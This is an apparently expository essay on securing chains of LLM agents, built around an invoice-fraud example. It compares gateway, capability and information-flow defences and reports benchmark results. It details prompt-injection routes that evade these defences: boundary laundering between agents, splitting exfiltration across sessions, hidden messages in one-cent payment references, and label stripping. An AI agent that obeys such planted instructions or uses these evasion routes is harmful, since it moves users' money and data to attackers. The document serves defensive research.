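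In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) define permissions mainly by resource, because agents invent actions that nobody thought to list. For example, a user could let an agent edit proposals but not budgets, whichever tool the agent picks. Ibrahim and Li also attach conditions to each delegation, such as an expiry time or a requirement for secure hardware, which the system checks at every request. An ordinary OAuth token, by contrast, keeps the contents it had when the server issued it.

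### Why reach can't grow down the chain

To prove his or any other limit on blast radius, a designer first has to define it as something measurable. Muruaga gives each resource a score from 0 to 1 for the harm its misuse could do. In the paper's illustrative figures, a shared team document scores 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72, an email sent outside the company 0.78 and a production database 0.88. Each link has a ceiling, and the gateway keeps a running total of what the chain has used so far. A link's blast radius is the set of resources in its scope whose score fits into what is left:

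blast radius = {resources in scope with score ≤ ceiling − used}

The proof compares a sub-agent with the link that delegated to it, its parent:

1. By the narrowing rule, every resource in the sub-agent's scope is also in the parent's.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than the parent's.
3. The sub-agent inherits everything the parent has used, so its "used" figure is at least as high.
4. From steps 2 and 3, the sub-agent has no more left than the parent.
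5. Any resource in the sub-agent's blast radius is therefore in the parent's scope (step 1), and its score fits into what the parent has left (step 4). So it is in the parent's blast radius too.
6. The same argument holds at the next handover, and so on to the end of the chain.

Suppose the orchestrator has used 0.2 of its 1.0 ceiling. The remaining 0.8 is enough to send an outside email. The default settings multiply the ceiling by 0.7 at each handover, so a sub-agent gets a ceiling of 0.7. It also inherits the 0.2 already used, which leaves it 0.5, enough to open the shared document but not the customer record.

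Step 3 is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. If the orchestrator had used 0.5 and its sub-agent's total started from zero, the sub-agent would have 0.7 left and the orchestrator only 0.5, so a compromised orchestrator could get a fresh allowance just by delegating. The proof also holds only if every link uses the same score for the same resource and the gateway updates the total before each action runs.

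The Blast Radius Monotonicity theorem guarantees only that reach doesn't grow along the chain, so a chain of ten agents with identical broad scopes satisfies it. It also compares each link only with the one above it, so two sub-agents that inherit the same 0.5 could together spend twice that amount unless the gateway charges both to a single account.

### Influence travels the other way

A compromised invoice agent can directly affect only one mailbox. The thief's invoice still leads to a 3,200-euro payment from the bank account, because the invoice agent sends its report to the orchestrator, which can order payments.

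This doesn't contradict the theorem, which counts only the actions that a link itself requests. If we also counted the actions that the invoice agent's reports can cause, the agent would reach as far as the orchestrator does. The fall from 8,100 reachable actions to 1.5 in Dantuluri and Sundi's broker experiment also leaves out actions caused through reports.

If a company decided which agents to protect first by blast radius alone, the invoice agent would come last, although it is the only one of the three that reads mail from strangers. A better ranking would also be based on which agents act on each agent's output.

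### Forbidden combinations

Reading confidential files and sending mail outside the company may each be legitimate, so a gateway that checks each request separately would allow both, and the files could leak. Muruaga's gateway therefore records which types of action the session has used and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. The rule applies in either order, so an agent that has sent an outside email can't open a confidential file later in the same session.

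An agent can leak data without performing any forbidden pair of actions if it adds an extra step. For example, it can read a file, write the contents into a new document and send that document through an internal channel. The company can address such leaks by forbidding specific ordered sequences of three or more actions.

If a harmful outcome requires two particular actions and the list forbids that pair, the gateway will refuse whichever action comes second because it has already recorded the first. This proof assumes that the list covers every harmful outcome and stays fixed during the session, and that the gateway handles requests one at a time. If it handled them concurrently, two agents could submit the two actions at the same instant, and each check might finish before the other action was recorded.

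Alice's job runs into a different problem, because the monthly invoice run has to read mail from strangers and then move money, which is an obvious pair of actions to forbid. Whoever starts a session can declare its purpose, and a declaration that names both actions lifts the ban on that pair. The gateway fixes these exceptions before the session starts, so planted text can't add one. But lifting the ban for Alice's job also removes all the protection it gave that job, including against the thief's invoice.

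### Tests with the attack already inside

Muruaga's security tests assume that the model has already failed. The tests on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks, ran no model. The benchmark supplies the agent's earlier steps, and the test checks only whether the gateway lets the attacker's next request through. Nothing would refuse that request without a gateway, so the starting attack success rate is 100 percent.

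For AgentDojo, a live agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on each task, and the test software inserted the benchmark's own attack request after the agent's first legitimate request. This produced 609 task-attack pairs.

| Benchmark and type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with one forbidden pair missing | 100% | 39.9% |
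| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The result depends on each tool's label as well as on the list of forbidden pairs. On a third benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because two tools, one of them named DataExfiltrationTool, were mislabelled as "write". With the right label, an existing rule would have stopped both.

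Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's analyser partly helps with incomplete lists. Before an agent goes into service, it checks every pair of permissions and reports any that would let the agent both read sensitive data and communicate with outsiders. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it checked all 28 pairs and also found a permission that no agent could obtain, because two rules conflicted. But the analyser uses the same labels, so it wouldn't have detected the mislabelled tools.

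On AgentDojo, 18 of the 609 attacks succeeded despite the gateway. Four got through because no rule forbade reading and then deleting. The other 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event during a job that writes to the calendar. Muruaga says neither group is a core limitation. That seems right for the first group, which one more rule would fix, but the second is the same problem as Alice's invoice, and finer labels would only reduce it.

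The gateway also stops some legitimate work. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, the agent completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of its users' tasks when the gateway refused everything that needed approval. The drop was largest in banking, where completed tasks fell from 68.8 to 50.0 percent. With a simulated person approving those requests, the agent completed 8.6 points fewer tasks overall. A real person would be slower and make mistakes.

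All three benchmarks are synthetic, and a single researcher wrote both the rules and the labels for them. A benchmark has a fixed set of attacks, so its author can list every forbidden pair, but a company can't know whether its own list is complete. Muruaga also wrote the adaptive attacks, which were meant to imitate someone who knows the design. The gateway blocked 23 of 24, and the paper lists the exception, an attack split across two sessions, as a known gap. A well-funded and motivated outside team might have thought of other attacks.

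### The right amount to the wrong account

The 60.4 percent in the table represents 308 attacks in which a single permitted action causes the damage. The thief's invoice is this kind of attack, so we can follow it through the gateway's checks as an example.

The payment agent proves its identity. Its scope covers payments and the bank account, and the job's declared purpose exempts it from the ban on paying after reading mail. The payment is within budget, the log is working, and Alice asked for suppliers to be paid. If the payment's impact score is below the threshold, nobody has to approve it, and 3,200 euros go to the thief.

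This is in-scope misuse, a harmful action that the link was authorized to take. Narrowing this kind of scope further would not help, because a payment agent needs permission to make payments. Only the account number in the request is wrong, so a defence has to check that number, have somebody approve it, or find out where it came from.

### Checking the account number

The simplest check is for the bank to keep a list of suppliers' account numbers and refuse payments to any other account. This works if the thief doesn't control how numbers get onto the list. If the invoice agent can update the list whenever a supplier writes that it has changed banks, the thief can pose as a supplier and have a different number added.

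A company with many kinds of tasks can't write such a list for every field of every tool. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules instead. It reads the user's task and produces rules such as "send Slack messages only to Alice", which ordinary software enforces. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether each change would allow anything new. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect at once, but somebody has to approve any that widen them.

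On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, even with every widening of the rules approved automatically. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and each widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of the changes widened the rules, so the reviewer would have had few changes to check.

Whether Alice gets a chance to stop the payment to the thief depends on the first rules. "Pay this month's invoices" contains no account numbers, so the model might begin with a rule that allows payments to any account. When the invoice agent reports the thief's number, a new rule that allows payments only to that account narrows the permissions, so the software applies it without asking Alice. If the first rules allow no payments, the same new rule widens the permissions, and Alice can refuse it, but she has to recognize that the number is wrong. Shi and colleagues list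 mistaken approvals among Progent's limits.

AgentCap checks where a value came from. The company marks certain details, such as a payment's recipient, as sensitive, and marks each source as trusted or untrusted. The gateway refuses the payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted sources. Invoices are untrusted, so this blocks payment to the thief, but it also blocks payment to the real paper supplier if the supplier's number appears only on its invoice. To pay anyone, the company has to add a trusted source, such as the supplier records in its books. The check then does the same job as the list at the bank.

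The two systems' effects on usefulness are hard to compare because they depend heavily on who writes the rules. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested both with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and found that, without attacks, agents completed 78.4 percent of tasks under AgentCap and 68.0 percent under Progent. AgentCap's rules were written by hand, while Progent's were generated by a model and often refused legitimate values they didn't cover. When Muruaga tested an earlier version of Progent with hand-written rules, it stopped every attack and was about as useful as Muruaga's own gateway.

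Some of the attacks that AgentCap let through on GPT-4o were meant only to make the agent write a certain text, which a gateway for tool requests doesn't check. The rest used a detail that nobody had marked as sensitive, or came in through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

### Approving the exact payment

AID-Guard refuses a payment if an agent changes any detail after Alice has approved it. It also deals with a fault specific to actions like payments. If the bank makes the payment but its reply gets lost, the payment agent may try again and pay the supplier twice on one approval. AID-Guard therefore keeps the approval reserved until the outcome of the first request is clear. It allows a replacement only after the payment service has confirmed that the first request had no effect and can't take effect later. All 210 trials with the test mode of Stripe, a payment company, ended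 as Tong and colleagues had predicted.

When an attacker had complete control of the agent, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and let through all 44 matching legitimate requests. But it made the agents much less useful:

| Model | Normal tasks completed without AID-Guard | With AID-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Qwen3 Max | 42 of 48 | 25 of 48 |

Most of the lost DeepSeek tasks failed because the agent used an approved tool with details slightly different from those approved. Alice's payment agent would probably lose fewer tasks this way, because an email can be worded in many ways, while a payment has few fields and all of them should match. In a separate test, approvals that allowed any suitable value, up to three times, raised completed tasks from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen, still without a harmful action in 864 attacked runs. A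 typical action also took longer with AID-Guard, at 6.8 seconds compared with 2.9 without it.

The approvals in these tests came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were all correct. Alice could approve a payment by mistake, and AID-Guard would carry it out.

### Following the number from its source

Information-flow control attaches a label to every piece of data, and the label stays with the data as it moves through a program. The best-known version for agents is CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues. Its planner model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, which might fetch invoices, extract the account numbers and make the payments. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the numbers. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an extension of the system, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy can refuse a tool request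 based on that information.

The planner never sees the invoice, so the thief's grey text can't add a step to the program. That alone stops many attacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests needed an action that the honest program would never contain.

Alice's program already includes a payment to the account number on the invoice, so the thief only has to supply a different number. A policy could refuse to pay any account number that comes from a stranger's email, but it would also block payment of genuine invoices.

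Garby and colleagues encountered this case in their tests. They built an agent in a programming language that tracks labels, with computer-checked security proofs. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent's program used endorsement, which marks an untrusted value as trusted so the task can proceed. When the researchers removed endorsement, the attack failed, but so did tasks that require making a payment based on a file. CaMeL's designers had found the same attack in their evaluation and placed it outside their threat model.

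The policies that would help Alice also reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. With policy checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs of the banking tasks on each of the two models tested, about half as many as with the checks off. Endorsement let the other agent complete tasks at roughly twice CaMeL's rate with checks on, but it also allowed the two thefts.

### When each agent is protected but the chain isn't

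CaMeL protects one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether a chain of agents that each run CaMeL is safe. They built a chain with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

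The database agent fetched the records, and the orchestrator had them summarized. Neither agent's planner saw the planted text, so neither did anything unusual. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator's messages as its user's instructions, so its planner read the planted text and added a step that sent the applicants' data to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also show that every chain with an untrusted data source has this weakness if an agent can put what it has read into its next message.

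Their remedy is to split each message into two parts. One contains instructions, and the software keeps out anything that came from a tool. The other contains data and its labels, and the next agent's planner can't read it.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, averaged over five models, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none when the messages were also split. The benchmark is too easy to be very informative about the strongest models, since no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence. On a set of professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest models. Splitting the messages lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point with those two models.

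In Alice's chain, split messages would stop an invoice that tries to give the payment agent a new instruction. With split messages alone, the thief's account number would still arrive as data and go to the bank. But the number would carry a label, so a check at the payment could detect that it came from a stranger's email two handovers earlier. Neither the payment agent's token nor a signed handover shows this. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested without such policies, so they didn't measure how well this works or what drawbacks it has.

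All of this assumes that the planner has not been tampered with. Tong and colleagues explicitly asked a model to carry out 44 attacks, which makes it behave roughly as a tampered model would. CaMeL contained 6 of the attacks, Progent 30 and AID-Guard all 44. The comparison favours AID-Guard, which was given the correct approvals from the answer key. CaMeL's low score is expected because it protects the planner from bad data but does little to contain a compromised planner.

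### Attacks spread over sessions

Muruaga's gateway let through one adaptive attack, in which the agent read the confidential data in one session and sent it out in another. The gateway starts each session with an empty record, so it did not detect the forbidden combination of reading and sending. AgentCap also checks combinations only within a single session, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave the tracking of stored memories to future work.

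It makes more sense to keep the history with the data than to keep the record forever. If the company kept the record forever, after a few weeks every agent would have read something confidential and none could send mail. If the invoice agent saves a note in September, the note should keep the labels "confidential" and "from a stranger's email" so that a check in October can use them. Every place agents store data then has to preserve the labels, including when a model rewrites the note in its own words.

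Even with careful tracking, a system can leak a secret over many attempts. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL retries when a policy blocks its program, and that the retry loop is outside the tracking. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on one bit of a secret, such as whether a balance is above a certain amount, so an attacker who can cause enough attempts can work out the whole secret.

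A thief can spread fraudulent payments across sessions without any special technique. Getting one false invoice for 5,000 euros paid each month takes 60,000 euros in a year, and each session looks normal. Budgets that reset with each job can't catch this, so the bank or the accounts department has to keep a running total for each recipient.

### Attacks that use several links

The rule against forbidden combinations still works if the attacker controls two agents in one session, because the gateway keeps one record for the whole session. If an invoice agent reads confidential data and a payment agent tries to send mail, the gateway treats the two actions as a forbidden pair, just as it would if a single agent had attempted both.

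Together, the two agents can still do more than either could alone. Bank transfers usually have room for a short reference text, so the invoice agent could pass pieces of the mailbox to the payment agent, which could send them to the thief as references on one-cent payments. The amounts are tiny, the job's declaration has lifted the ban on reading mail and then paying, and a gateway that classes these requests as payments won't detect that they also carry messages.

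Labels should expose this leak, but only if the software at every link that handles them is uncompromised. Hostile code in the orchestrator could strip the labels from the thief's account number, or move the number into the part of the message reserved for trusted instructions, and the payment agent's software could not detect either change.

A list of approved account numbers at the bank stops both the false invoice and the one-cent messages, and it doesn't depend on any of the three agents. Someone at the company still has to confirm each new account number by calling the supplier at a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.
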